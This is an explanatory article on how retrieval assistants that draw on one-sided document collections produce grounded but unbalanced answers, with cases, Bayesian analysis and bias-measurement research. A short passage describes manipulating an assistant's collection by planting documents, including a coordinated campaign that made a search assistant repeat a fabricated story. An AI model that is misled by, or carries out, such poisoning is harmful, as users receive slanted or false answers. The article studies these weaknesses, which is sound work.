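# Retrieval assistants built on one-sided document collections, and how they can give balanced answers

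## How a retrieval assistant works and how its documents come to be one-sided

A retrieval assistant is a language model that searches a set of documents and answers from the passages it finds, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists systems that use RAG on aviation accident reports, industrial logs, corporate reports and school textbooks. Search engines such as Perplexity use it on the open web. The documents an assistant can search are its collection, also called a "corpus" or "knowledge base" in technical papers. The collection's owner, usually the organisation that deploys the assistant, decides what goes into it.

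For many questions that decision hardly matters. The manufacturer's manual, for example, is the right place to look up a dishwasher's error code. The decision matters more for contested questions, where informed people hold competing positions and neither the evidence nor shared values settle the matter. A collection is one-sided if it has few or no documents representing a serious position on such a question. An assistant can then write an answer that covers only part of the debate, even though every sentence is true and has a citation.

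### From documents to an answer

In an invented example, a landlords' association puts an assistant on its website. The assistant's collection consists of 200 of the association's own research briefs, submissions to legislators and surveys of members. A visitor asks whether rent control reduces housing supply.

Most of the work happens before the visitor arrives. Software splits each paper into passages, typically a few hundred words long, because a whole paper covers too many subjects to compare well with a short question. At 20 passages a paper, the association has 4,000 passages. A separate model, the embedder, turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The embedder is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. An index, a database built to find similar vectors quickly, stores each vector with a link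 to its passage and paper.

When the question comes in, the embedder turns it into a vector too. The retriever, the component that ranks passages by closeness to the question, compares the question's vector *q* with each passage's vector *p*. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{closeness}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means that the two vectors point almost the same way. The retriever sorts the passages by this number and returns the top few, say eight. The other 3,992 are not used in the answer. Many systems also combine vector search with keyword matching, or use a slower second model to re-rank a longer first list. Yang and colleagues describe examples of both and point out that such methods are designed to find more relevant passages, without constraining which side those passages take. Eight highly relevant passages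 can therefore all argue for the same side.

Software then combines the owner's instructions, the eight passages and the question into a prompt for the generator, the language model that writes the answer. The instructions typically require the generator to answer only from the passages, to cite them, and to state when they contain no answer. The generator then writes a few paragraphs with links to the papers. Some assistants search several times and reword the query between rounds, but every round searches the same collection.

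The association's visitor might read: "Yes. Rent control reduces the supply of rental housing. Owners sell or convert controlled flats, and developers invest elsewhere." Each sentence links to one of the association's briefs, and the brief supports it.

### Why owners restrict the collection

Owners usually have good reasons to keep a collection small. Without retrieval, a language model sometimes invents facts, and its knowledge is limited to its training data. Retrieval eases both problems, and an owner can replace an outdated document in minutes without retraining the model. Owners also want to control which sources the assistant uses. An airline is responsible for what its assistant tells passengers about refunds, so it wants the answer to come from its own conditions of carriage and not from a travel forum.

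In medicine, a tight restriction can be a safety measure. LLMind Chat, which Yang and colleagues mention, draws only on ICD-11, the current edition of the International Classification of Diseases. Consumer Reports similarly advises patients to tell general chatbots to rely only on major medical institutions, government websites and studies in reputable journals. So a narrow collection is not evidence of bad faith. The selection rule, stated or unstated, determines which documents are included, and it matters because it affects which positions are represented on a given question. A rule that excludes cranks can also exclude competent dissenters, so that the visitor sees neither group's views.

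### Four routes to a one-sided collection

An owner can make a collection one-sided most directly by choosing documents that favor one side. Suppose the landlords' association had searched all the research on rent control and loaded only the papers that found harm. Every document would be genuine, many would come from independent academics, and the collection would look far more impartial than one made up of the association's own briefs. An owner can get a similar effect with less reading by choosing publishers based on their politics.

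An owner can also collect only its own material, as the association in the example does. The collection then has its authors' slant even if nobody rejects a document. A very large example is America.gov, a chatbot that the US government launched on September 29, 2026, with the promise of "simple answers only from official government sources", as the physician and CBS News correspondent Gounder (2026) reported in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. By its own description, the site turns 29,000 websites into one, according to Scribner (2026) in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*.

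On its first day, the America.gov chatbot often contradicted the president's views. When Associated Press reporters asked about the 2020 election, it replied that official federal sources do not show fraud that changed the outcome (Kinnard, Rugaber and Weissert, 2026, *Trump touts America.gov, but its AI answers undercut many of his statements*). The next day, when asked whether inflation under President Biden was the worst ever, it said no and pointed to the official consumer price record, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). A government's files can contain a good deal of disagreement, even though they have a single owner, because they come from statistical agencies, courts and earlier administrations.

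America.gov's health answers cite agencies that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. runs as health secretary. One of them, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), changed its website in November 2025 to suggest that vaccines may cause autism, according to Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025), an openly hostile account. Large studies have found no such link. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reported that by August 2026 many pediatricians were saying they could no longer direct families to the CDC as a trusted source, and some had begun to write their own guidance. A collection limited to federal pages would leave out that guidance, and with it the mainstream medical position. An owner that writes its assistant's sources can also change them, and the assistant will cite the new version just as it cited the old one.

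America.gov also shows how hard it is to diagnose a slant from outside. During the launch event, the chatbot began to decline some political questions. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, got refusals the next morning while colleagues elsewhere got answers. By publication, Lotz was getting answers again. The service runs on two models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and stores some answers for up to two hours. A former federal technology official told Lotz that either fact, or chance, could explain the changes. New instructions from the administration could also explain them. Outsiders cannot tell which it was without access to the configuration, though the documents are the least likely thing to have changed back and forth within a day.

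A collection can become one-sided even when its owner loads every document they can get, because the available literature is skewed. Researchers write up striking results more readily than null results, and journals are more likely to accept the striking ones. A trade body can pay for a report and give it away, while the academic paper that disputes it may be behind a paywall and the owner may have no licence to copy it. A librarian who gathered every free document on rent control, without favouring either side, would still end up with a skewed collection. The skew is hard to notice because there are no rejected documents to inspect.

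Outsiders can also slant a collection by adding documents to it, since many collections grow through web crawling, user uploads or automated feeds. Marketers already do this openly. *How Perplexity Actually Picks Sources (I Read The Stream, Not The Answers)* (Mohanadasan, 2026), for example, advises businesses on how to get Perplexity to cite them. *Everything is not okay with DuckDuckGo and its AI* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports that a coordinated effort in June 2026 led the search assistant of DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused search engine, to repeat a fabricated story. Yang and colleagues study a subtler attack, in which someone inserts documents that are accurate but all argue for one side. The association's closed set of 200 papers is nearly immune to such tampering, whereas an assistant that searches the open web is exposed to it every day. However, a closed collection also shuts out documents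 that could counter the owner's slant.

The routes differ greatly in who is to blame, but they can all give the generator the same input, which is eight passages on one side of the question with no information about how they got there.

### Why a grounded answer can be unbalanced

An answer is grounded when the retrieved passages support all of its claims. Anyone with the answer and the passages can check this by splitting the answer into single claims and looking each one up. RAGAS, a set of measures for scoring retrieval assistants, automates roughly this procedure under the name "faithfulness". Citations alone do not prove that an answer is grounded. The Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that AI search tools fabricated links. A grounded answer can also be false, for example when it faithfully repeats a fabricated web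 page.

A balanced answer gives each serious position the weight it merits, which need not be equal weight. Checking for balance requires knowledge of the debate outside the collection, which comparing the answer with its own passages cannot provide. RAGAS also has measures for whether an answer addresses the question and whether the retrieved passages are relevant and sufficient. As Yang and colleagues note, none of them directly measures skew toward one stance, so an answer that faithfully restates one-sided passages can still score well.

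The association's answer about rent control would pass a grounding check. But it leaves out that many rent-control laws exempt new buildings, which is why some researchers expect, and report, little effect on construction even where owners withdraw existing flats from the rental market. It also leaves out the argument that letting tenants stay in their homes may be worth some loss of supply. The association could still be right on the narrow question it was asked. Many economists think that rent control shrinks the rental stock, and a balanced answer would give their view considerable weight. But the visitor cannot learn from this assistant how strong the opposing case is, or whether there is one.

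An answer can also be balanced but partly ungrounded. A capable generator whose training data covered rent control could draw on that training to write a fair survey of the debate, even if all eight passages came from landlords. The usual instruction to use only the passages forbids this. The instruction is meant to stop the model from inventing facts, and it does, but it also works against balance. Yang and colleagues make the general point that the more faithfully a model follows its retrieved material, the more likely the stances in that material are to carry over into the answer.

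### Truth Search AI

The best-known real case of an assistant with politically narrow sources is less clear-cut than the landlords' example. On August 6, 2025, Trump Media, which runs President Trump's social network Truth Social, announced a public test of Truth Search AI, a search tool that uses Perplexity's technology (Trump Media, 2025). The Independent quoted Trump Media's promise to "exponentially increase the amount of information available to its users".

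Perplexity sells access to its search engine through a programming interface that lets each customer choose which websites answers may draw on. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* reports that, according to a Perplexity spokesperson, Truth Social would be responsible for any such limit. In the Washington Post's *New chatbot on Trump’s Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him* (Harwell, 2025), Perplexity first said that Truth Social had used the source-selection feature, then said only that it "probably" had, because Perplexity does not see what its customers configure. Trump Media's announcement mentioned no restrictions. Truth Social's limit on sources is therefore inferred from the citations in its answers, which make the inference fairly safe.

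Axios put seven questions to Truth Social's Truth Search AI and to the free public version of Perplexity at about the same time. Fox News was the most common or only source in all seven of Truth Search AI's answers, and its other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. Public Perplexity cited Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico, among others. The two tools had no sources in common, but most of their answers were similar.

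Some of the answers contradicted the president. Harwell found that the tool described tariffs as a tax on Americans, denied that the 2020 election had been stolen, and rejected Trump's claim that tariffs were lifting the stock market. When asked to name the best president, it reported polls that put Barack Obama first in favourability among living presidents, citing a Fox News article. Android Authority's *I pit Truth Social's Perplexity-powered Truth AI against Perplexity Pro* (2025) compared the tool with Perplexity's paid version and also found a narrow, conservative set of sources but no significant bias in the answers.

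Part of the reason the narrow sources did not produce narrower answers is probably that choosing publishers is a crude way of choosing stances. Fox News has a political leaning, but it also reports polls, court verdicts and crime statistics, and a retriever that looks for the passage closest to a factual question will tend to find that kind of reporting. The generator's training may also have contributed. None of these tests can separate the two influences, because the testers saw only the finished answers and their links.

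The questions also gave the tool little opportunity to show bias. Who lost the 2020 election and which crimes a court convicted Trump of are matters of record, which a one-sided collection can do little to distort. The closest thing to a contested question was Android Authority's request for the successes and criticisms of the Biden administration's economic policies, and the tool listed both in equal measure. That is mildly reassuring, but Android Authority had asked for both sides, which the landlords' visitor did not do. On a question about public sentiment towards the Trump administration, the tool's overall analysis matched Perplexity Pro's, but its approval figures were significantly off.

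The product seems to have changed little since. A few months after the launch, The Bulwark, a political news site critical of Trump, repeated the exercise, and the tool again answered that tariffs fall mainly on American businesses and consumers. Mediaite's *Truth Social’s New AI Tool Hammers Trump Over Tariffs* quotes the answer. CJR's *Going Nuclear* (2026) reports that the tool kept crashing when a reporter tried it in May 2026. When it did answer a question about the latest news on the Iran war, all ten of its sources were from Fox News.

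Truth Search AI is therefore weak evidence that one-sided sources are harmless. Its sources are news organisations that cover every subject and publish many facts unfavourable to the politicians they support. The landlords' 200 papers all come from one organisation with a financial interest in the answer, and they may include nothing comparable to the Fox News article about Obama's popularity.

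## What can be learned from evidence that an interested party selected

A visitor to the landlords' website can open each study the assistant cites and confirm that it found what the answer reports. But how much the studies should change the visitor's mind also depends on how many other studies the association could have cited and what it does with unfavourable ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much these two factors can matter.

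### What five favourable studies are worth

Suppose the answer cites five studies, all of which found that rent control reduces the supply of housing. Assume that a study favours the association's view with probability 0.7 if the view is right and 0.4 if it is wrong, that the studies err independently, and that the visitor initially gives the view a 50% chance of being right.

A visitor who takes the five studies at face value treats them as a random sample of the research. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the view is right than if it is wrong, is then

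$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.4}\right)^5 = 1.75^5 \approx 16.4$$

The odds go from even to 16.4 to 1, and the visitor ends up 94% confident that the association is right.

Now suppose that the association had *n* studies to choose from, and that it shows five favourable ones whenever it has at least five. The visitor sees the same five studies but has learned only that the pool contained five or more favourable ones. If *X* is the number of favourable studies in the pool, the likelihood ratio becomes

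$$\frac{P(X\ge 5\mid n,\ 0.7)}{P(X\ge 5\mid n,\ 0.4)}$$

| Studies in the pool | Chance of having five to show if the view is right | Same chance if the view is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Visitor's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 1% | 16.4 | 94% |
| 8 | 81% | 17% | 4.6 | 82% |
| 12 | 99% | 56% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 95% | 1.05 | 51% |

The association can almost always find five favourable studies in a pool of 20, even if its view is wrong, so those five are hardly evidence at all. The full tally would be very informative, because about 14 of the 20 should be favourable if the view is right and about 8 if it is wrong. The assistant's answer could look the same with either tally, but a visitor who learned the tally would be 98% confident in the association's view if it was 14 and 2% confident if it was 8.

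Visitors seldom know the size of the pool, but even a slight suspicion that the studies were picked from a larger one should lower their confidence a good deal. Suppose a visitor thinks there is a 90% chance that the five studies are all there is, and a 10% chance that the association picked them from 20. The visitor should then be 71% confident in the view, not 94%. Five favourable results out of five are unlikely even if the view is right, whereas a pool of 20 will almost certainly contain five favourable results, so seeing five out of five is itself evidence of a larger pool.

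The selection rule matters as much as the pool. If the association showed every favourable study it had, five citations from a known pool of eight would mean the other three were unfavourable, and the visitor should be 67% confident. Five from a known pool of 20 would be strong evidence against the association. The first rule is closer to how a retrieval assistant works, because the retriever returns a fixed number of passages however many studies exist.

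A reader who knows the selection rule can avoid overconfidence but cannot recover the missing information. Suppose a legislator will vote to repeal rent control if at least 80% confident that it reduces supply. Shown five favourable studies from a pool of eight, a legislator who knows the rule is 82% confident and votes for repeal. Given the full tally, the same legislator would vote for repeal only if at least six of the eight studies were favourable. If the association's view is wrong, it will have at least five favourable studies 17% of the time but at least six only 5% of the time. Selection therefore more than triples the chance of a mistaken vote for repeal, even though the legislator understands the rule. It also raises the chance of a vote for repeal if the view is right, from 55% to 81%.

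All of this assumes that the studies err independently, which favours the association. If all five rest on one survey of its members, they provide no more evidence than a single favourable study, which raises an undecided visitor's confidence only to 64%.

### Why silence might count as bad news

In theory, selection of this kind can fail when the audience expects it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. In Milgrom's model, buyers expect any information a seller withholds to be unfavourable to the product, so a seller with anything good to report does better to report it. Economists call this unravelling.

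Suppose readers know that the association holds ten studies, and every tally from zero to ten favourable studies is equally likely. The association can publish the tally or keep quiet, but it cannot lie. If readers took silence to mean an average tally of five, an association with six or more would publish. Silence would then mean five or fewer, or 2.5 on average, so an association with three, four or five would publish too. Silence would now mean two or fewer, or one on average, so an association with two would publish, and then so would an association with one. Only an association with no favourable studies gains nothing by publishing, so readers can infer from silence that it has none.

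This reasoning rests on several premises, most of which are doubtful for someone reading an assistant's answer. If it held for the landlords' assistant, visitors would have little to worry about. An association with 14 favourable studies out of 20 would want to give the tally, because 98% confidence is better for it than 51%, and a reader who saw five studies and no tally could infer that the tally was poor.

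1. Readers must know that the sender has the information. The visitor does not know whether the association holds any studies that found no harm. It may never have come across them, or may have no licence to copy them. As long as silence can have innocent explanations, an owner that is hiding something looks the same as one that has nothing more to show.
2. Readers must know which way the sender's interest runs. That is plain on a landlords' website. It is much less plain when a company deploys an assistant under a neutral name, with a collection that a supplier put together.
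3. Readers must notice the silence. A car buyer who asks about the brakes and gets no reply will notice. A visitor who asks about rent control gets a few fluent paragraphs with links, and no gap where a dissenting study would have gone.
4. The sender must be able to prove what it discloses, at little cost. This works for a single study, which the visitor can open and read. It does not work for the claim that there are no other studies, unless someone independent keeps a register.
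5. Readers must draw the sceptical conclusion, and senders must expect them to. Experimenters have tested this premise directly.

### How people treat evidence they cannot see

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument in a laboratory game. A sender had private information and could disclose it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. Unravelling stopped partway because some senders correctly expected to gain by withholding information.

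Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, told participants exactly how the selection worked, which gave them a better chance of accounting for it. Participants in a laboratory at the University of Bonn earned money for estimating the average of six numbers, which a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess. If there were fewer than three of these, it added others at random to make three. It hid the rest. Participants had to pass a quiz on the procedure before starting.

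The 74 people in the main group saw only the selected numbers. A control group of 38 also saw a stand-in for each hidden number, 70 if the number was below 100 and 130 if it was above. Participants in the main group could have worked out the same values, so both groups had the same information.

In one task, the first number was 150 and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and the best estimate of the average of all six numbers was 110. The control group's mean answer was 109.8. The main group's was 119.4, about halfway between the best estimate and the 130 they would get by ignoring the hidden numbers.

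Enke scored every answer on a scale where 0 means the participant took full account of the hidden numbers and 1 means they ignored them. Over eight tasks, the main group scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group. The intermediate average came mostly from combining participants who used very different methods. In the main group and two variants of it, 60% of participants were best described as using either exactly the right method or a plain average of the visible numbers. Very few consistently made a partial correction.

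Enke concludes that many participants never thought of the hidden numbers. Most could do the arithmetic, since almost 80% answered correctly when asked directly for the expected average of numbers that were all above 100, or all below it. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown reduced the average score from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. Neglect increased when the visible numbers were harder to average, even though the hidden ones were just as easy to infer. Enke concludes from this that people who are busy with what is in front of them are less likely to think of what is missing. Reading a long answer full of citations probably has the same effect.

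The two experiments differ on feedback. Jin and colleagues found that people were not sceptical enough without repeated feedback, while Enke's participants did no better after seeing the true answers to six practice tasks. The difference hardly matters for an assistant's users, because they seldom get any feedback. The landlords' visitor, for example, would not be told later what the missing studies found.

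Selection neglect also appears when nobody is trying to persuade. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' outcomes. The bias was worse when the others were more sophisticated, probably because sophisticated investors take on only the better projects, so the visible outcomes are better than those of a typical project.

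These experiments were games with numbers, and a tenant may be warier of a landlords' association than a participant in Bonn was of a computer. But Enke's participants knew how the numbers were selected, knew how many were missing and had money at stake. A tenant using the association's assistant has none of these advantages. The experiments did not test whether the language model that writes the answer discounts an interested source any better than people do.

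### The antidepressant trials

Outside the laboratory, researchers can seldom see what an interested party left out. Antidepressants are an exception. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether or not it publishes them. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical literature. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients, and 31% of the trials had never been published.

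The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It considered the results of the other 36 negative or questionable. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of similar cases, 22 of these 36 were not published, 11 appeared in articles that conveyed a positive outcome, and only 3 appeared in articles that did not. A doctor who read every published article would have counted 94% of the trials in them as positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's files.

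The drugs also beat placebo in the FDA's data, so selection exaggerated a real effect. The average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published record inflated it by about a third. The FDA's data showed a smaller effect than the journals for every drug, by between 10% and 41%. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that 67% of bupropion trials were missing from the literature, but no fluoxetine trials were. Fluoxetine's effect was still 10% smaller in the FDA's data, and that difference must come from selective reporting within the published articles.

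An assistant that searched every published trial of these drugs could faithfully report that 94% had succeeded. The 11 trials misleadingly reported as positive are a harder problem than the 22 missing ones, because the five-study calculation assumes that each document reports its own result accurately. If some don't, even a reader who knows the exact size of the pool will miscount the results.

The gap has since narrowed. In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 trials that the FDA judged positive appeared as positive in journals. Of the other 15, journals reported 7 (47%) in line with the FDA's verdict. The figure for the older drugs was 11%, based on a slightly different count from the one above. The newer drugs' average effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, and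 the difference disappeared in an analysis limited to doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

Between the two groups of drugs, leading medical journals began to require companies to register trials in advance, and US law then made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think such changes played a major role in the improvement, though they say lawsuits and critical publications might have caused it anyway. A register shows how many trials there were to select from, which is information the landlords' visitor lacks. Research on rent control has no comparable record of every study started.

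### When selective sharing does the most damage

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model of a propagandist who shares other people's research without interfering with it. Their main example is the tobacco industry. In 1954, the industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research on smoking.

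The scientists in the model choose between two options, which can be thought of as medical treatments. Treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but at first nobody knows whether it is better than A. In each round, the scientists who favour B test it on a number of patients and share the results with colleagues. Policymakers start out sceptical of B and hear from some of the scientists. They also hear from the propagandist, who sees every result and passes on only those in which B worked less than half the time.

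Everyone in the model does honest research, and all the results are real. Even so, over a wide range of settings, the scientists became more than 99% confident that B was better while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Without the propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs were highly accurate and lagged only slightly behind the scientists'.

The propagandist depends on studies that point the wrong way by chance, which are common when studies are small. If B works 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-patient studies will show it working in fewer than half of the patients. With 100 patients per study the share is about 13%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%. Spending a fixed research budget on a few large studies instead of many small ones therefore gives the propagandist fewer misleading results to use. Adding scientists does not reliably help. If policymakers still listen to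 the same number of them, the extra scientists also give the propagandist more misleading results to pass on, much as the landlords did better with a pool of 20 studies than with a pool of eight.

Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a propagandist who runs studies and publishes only the convenient ones. A propagandist who can afford to treat 1,000 patients does best by running 1,000 studies of one patient each and publishing the 450 or so in which B failed. But Weatherall and colleagues consider sharing other people's results more effective in many cases, especially when there are many scientists and the effect is hard to detect. It also costs less, and it is less risky because readers can dismiss industry research on account of who paid for it. On this view, the landlords' association would do better to replace its own briefs with well-chosen academic papers.

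The policymakers in the model are rational only in a limited sense. They apply Bayes' rule to each result but, like the visitor who ends up at 94%, treat the propagandist's selection as ordinary evidence. The model therefore measures how far policymakers are misled when they ignore selection, and does not show that a reader who allowed for it would be misled as badly. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers might allow for filtered evidence when they update, but warn that some reasonable-looking ways of discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently polarised.

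In another version, a journalist replaces the propagandist and becomes the policymakers' only source. The journalist tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. On average, the policymakers never did better than when the journalist reported two random results or all of them, and in many settings they did substantially worse. They still moved towards the truth, but more slowly, because each result in favour of B came with one against it. An assistant that always cited one study for and one against would slow its readers' progress towards the truth in the same way whenever most of the evidence was on one side.

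Policymakers who heard from more scientists directly were harder to mislead, whether the propagandist shared other people's studies or ran its own. The visitor to the landlords' association could get the same protection by reading research the association did not choose.

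## How search within the collection adds to or reduces the slant

The few passages that a retriever returns for a question can be more or less one-sided than the collection, even by chance. If 70% of a large collection criticises rent control and 30% defends it, five passages drawn at random will all be critical about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Retrievers rank passages instead of drawing them at random, and the ranking can make an all-critical set much more likely.

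### How 70 to 30 becomes five to nothing

Suppose a public library with no stake in the rent control debate runs an assistant, and its collection holds ten passages on the subject. Seven criticise rent control and three defend it. A visitor asks whether rent control reduces housing supply, and the retriever returns the five passages that score closest to the question. The scores are hypothetical.

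| Rank | Passage | Side | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Industry report on supply, summary | Critical | 0.86 |
| 2 | Press release for the same report | Critical | 0.85 |
| 3 | Conclusion of the same report | Critical | 0.84 |
| 4 | Article on owners converting flats | Critical | 0.81 |
| 5 | Survey of developers | Critical | 0.79 |
| 6 | Study of building under a law that exempts new homes | Defends | 0.77 |
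| 7 | Brief on poor maintenance | Critical | 0.74 |
| 8 | Study of tenants who kept their homes | Defends | 0.70 |
| 9 | History of one city's rent law | Critical | 0.66 |
| 10 | Tenants' union paper on evictions | Defends | 0.61 |

The generator receives five passages, all critical. The sixth-ranked passage is directly relevant to the question but scores 0.02 too low to be included. If the generator received eight passages, six would be critical and two would not. Three of the five passages come from one report. If the library kept only that report's summary, the sixth passage would be included, and the split would be four critical passages to one that is not.

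The wording of the visitor's question also affects which passages rank highest. Critics of rent control write mostly about buildings and its defenders mostly about tenants, so a question about supply matches the critics' passages more closely, even if it is phrased neutrally. If the visitor asked whether rent control keeps people in their homes, the search would probably rank the eighth and tenth passages near the top.

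### What closeness scores miss

Embedding similarity reflects a passage's subject much better than its stance. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) gave three embedders a claim and an instruction to find arguments for or against it. Of the arguments the best embedder retrieved, 39.7% concerned the right claim but took the wrong side. If the two sides were equally common, a retriever that ignored the instruction would do only slightly worse. Re-ranking the results with a second model reduced the figure only to 38.5%.

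Retraining the embedder on arguments from opposite sides cut the error to 2%. But on one test set, the share of retrieved arguments that took the requested stance on the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Sparacino and colleagues got better results by training on more varied examples, at least for the more powerful embedders.

An embedder that barely captures stance is unlikely to favor one side when both write about the same thing in the same words, so its search results will tend to have the same mix of views as the collection. It also can't be relied on to find documents from the other side, even when a user explicitly asks for them.

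Searches often miss some of the positions on a contested question. Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, collected about 3,200 contested questions from debate sites and opinion surveys, with an average of 2.3 perspectives each. A language model judged which perspectives appeared in the top five passages. The best combination of retriever and collection covered every perspective on only about 40% of the questions, even though it searched a web snapshot of 906 million passages, which almost certainly contained both sides of most debates. About a third of the passages it retrieved expressed none of the listed perspectives, so not every miss was a one-sided result. With Wikipedia as the collection, the best retriever covered every perspective on 18% of the questions.

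Near-duplicates are common even in standard research collections. *Ragnarök* (2024) removed them from a widely used set of web documents, shrinking it by 8.35%. Software that splits documents into overlapping passages creates more of them. On a contested question, the extra copies probably favour the side with the larger publicity budget, since a well-funded group can issue one finding as a report, a summary and a press release. *Finding the Right Balance* (2026) proposes that retrievers diversify their results when the top few contain fewer distinct documents than the question needs. A contested question needs at least one document for each serious position.

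The order of search results can favor one side even when both sides have the same number of documents. In *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024) scored rankings from 0 for the most balanced order of a given set of documents to 1 for the most lopsided. The score therefore measures the retriever's contribution to the slant separately from the collection's. On real web pages, seven open-source systems and Google all scored between 0.63 and 0.67. The open-source system with the most balanced rankings was also among the worst at finding relevant pages.

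Ziems and colleagues also showed people rankings that put one side first. Those who opened at least one result shifted towards that side, but there was no clear effect across all participants. People using a search engine can scroll down to lower-ranked results, but a retrieval assistant discards any that fall below its cut-off.

### How much of the slant reaches the answer

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured slant at each stage on the same scale. In their political test, a text scores 1 if it expresses a conservative view, −1 if it expresses a liberal one, and 0 if it expresses both or neither. The bias of a set of texts *S* is the average:

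$$b=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\big(b_1(s)-b_2(s)\big)$$

Here *b*₁ is 1 for a text with a conservative view and *b*₂ is 1 for a text with a liberal view. Collection bias is the average over all documents. Embedder bias is the average over the top-ranked document for each question, so it includes any slant from the collection. Generator bias is the average over answers written without a document, and system bias is the average over those written with the top document in the prompt. A language model labelled the documents. It agreed with human annotators 60% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 64% of the time.

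Kim and colleagues used 200 political test questions, each with one liberal and one conservative answer to choose from. They propose that system bias *R* depends on embedder bias *E* and generator bias *L* as follows:

$$R=s\cdot E+L+\varepsilon$$

The sensitivity *s* measures how strongly the generator responds to the documents' slant, and *ε* covers everything else, such as documents that don't fit the question.

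To test the effect of the collection, researchers assembled 2,564 political documents, half liberal and half conservative, and varied the proportions. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, answered from the top document. With the original embedder, the system's bias rose roughly linearly with the collection's bias. On average, then, even a mildly slanted collection produces somewhat slanted answers, with no threshold below which the slant disappears.

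The relationship was no longer linear when the embedder had been heavily retrained to favour conservative documents. This is probably because such an embedder keeps finding conservative documents as their share of the collection falls, until hardly any are left, so the collection's proportions matter little over much of the range.

Their figures also suggest that the generator's own leaning can matter less than the equation implies. Llama 405B scored −0.81 without a document. It scored −0.47 with the original embedder, whose bias was −0.43, and zero with an embedder bias of 0.04. A line through the two points with an embedder has a slope of about 1 and passes almost through the origin. Given a document, this generator took on nearly all of the document's slant and lost nearly all of its own, so *ε* has to account for the difference in the equation. The much smaller Llama 8B was less responsive,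 reaching zero only at an embedder bias of 0.40, which is what a 70 to 30 majority of conservative documents would give.

Retraining the embedder, which has 109 million parameters, took less than two hours per version on one graphics processor. Kim and colleagues trained 120 versions, half for politics and half for a parallel test on gender. For most of the generators they tried, at least one version brought political bias to about zero. Search quality fell at most modestly. On a standard measure of how relevant the top-ranked document is, the original embedder scored 0.526 out of 1, and the best political versions for the six main generators scored between 0.481 and 0.526. A simpler remedy, picking at random from the top eight documents, did not noticeably change the bias because most of the eight leaned the same way.

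An owner would still have to know which way to retrain the embedder and how far. The right amount of retraining differed between generators, and Kim and colleagues offer no ready way to find it without building a test set. An embedder retrained to favour conservative documents would presumably add to the slant on a collection like Truth Search AI's.

### Correcting the ranking for several passages

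Most assistants give the generator more than one passage. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the equation to the top two, three and five, with a separate weight *w* for each position *p* in the ranking:

$$R=\sum_{p=1}^{k} w_p E_p + L+\varepsilon$$

To estimate the weights, they set the probability of a conservative document at each position, ran 200 political questions, and recorded the system's bias, repeating this for many combinations of probabilities. The fitted equation explained between 90% and 99% of the variation in bias across combinations it had not been fitted to. In a parallel test on gender, it did worse for some generators, and in one case explained only 40%. On political questions, Llama 8B and Google's Gemma 9B gave the most weight to the earliest passages, while Qwen 7B weighted them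 more evenly. So for some generators, moving a passage from fifth place to first changes its influence even if the mix of passages stays the same.

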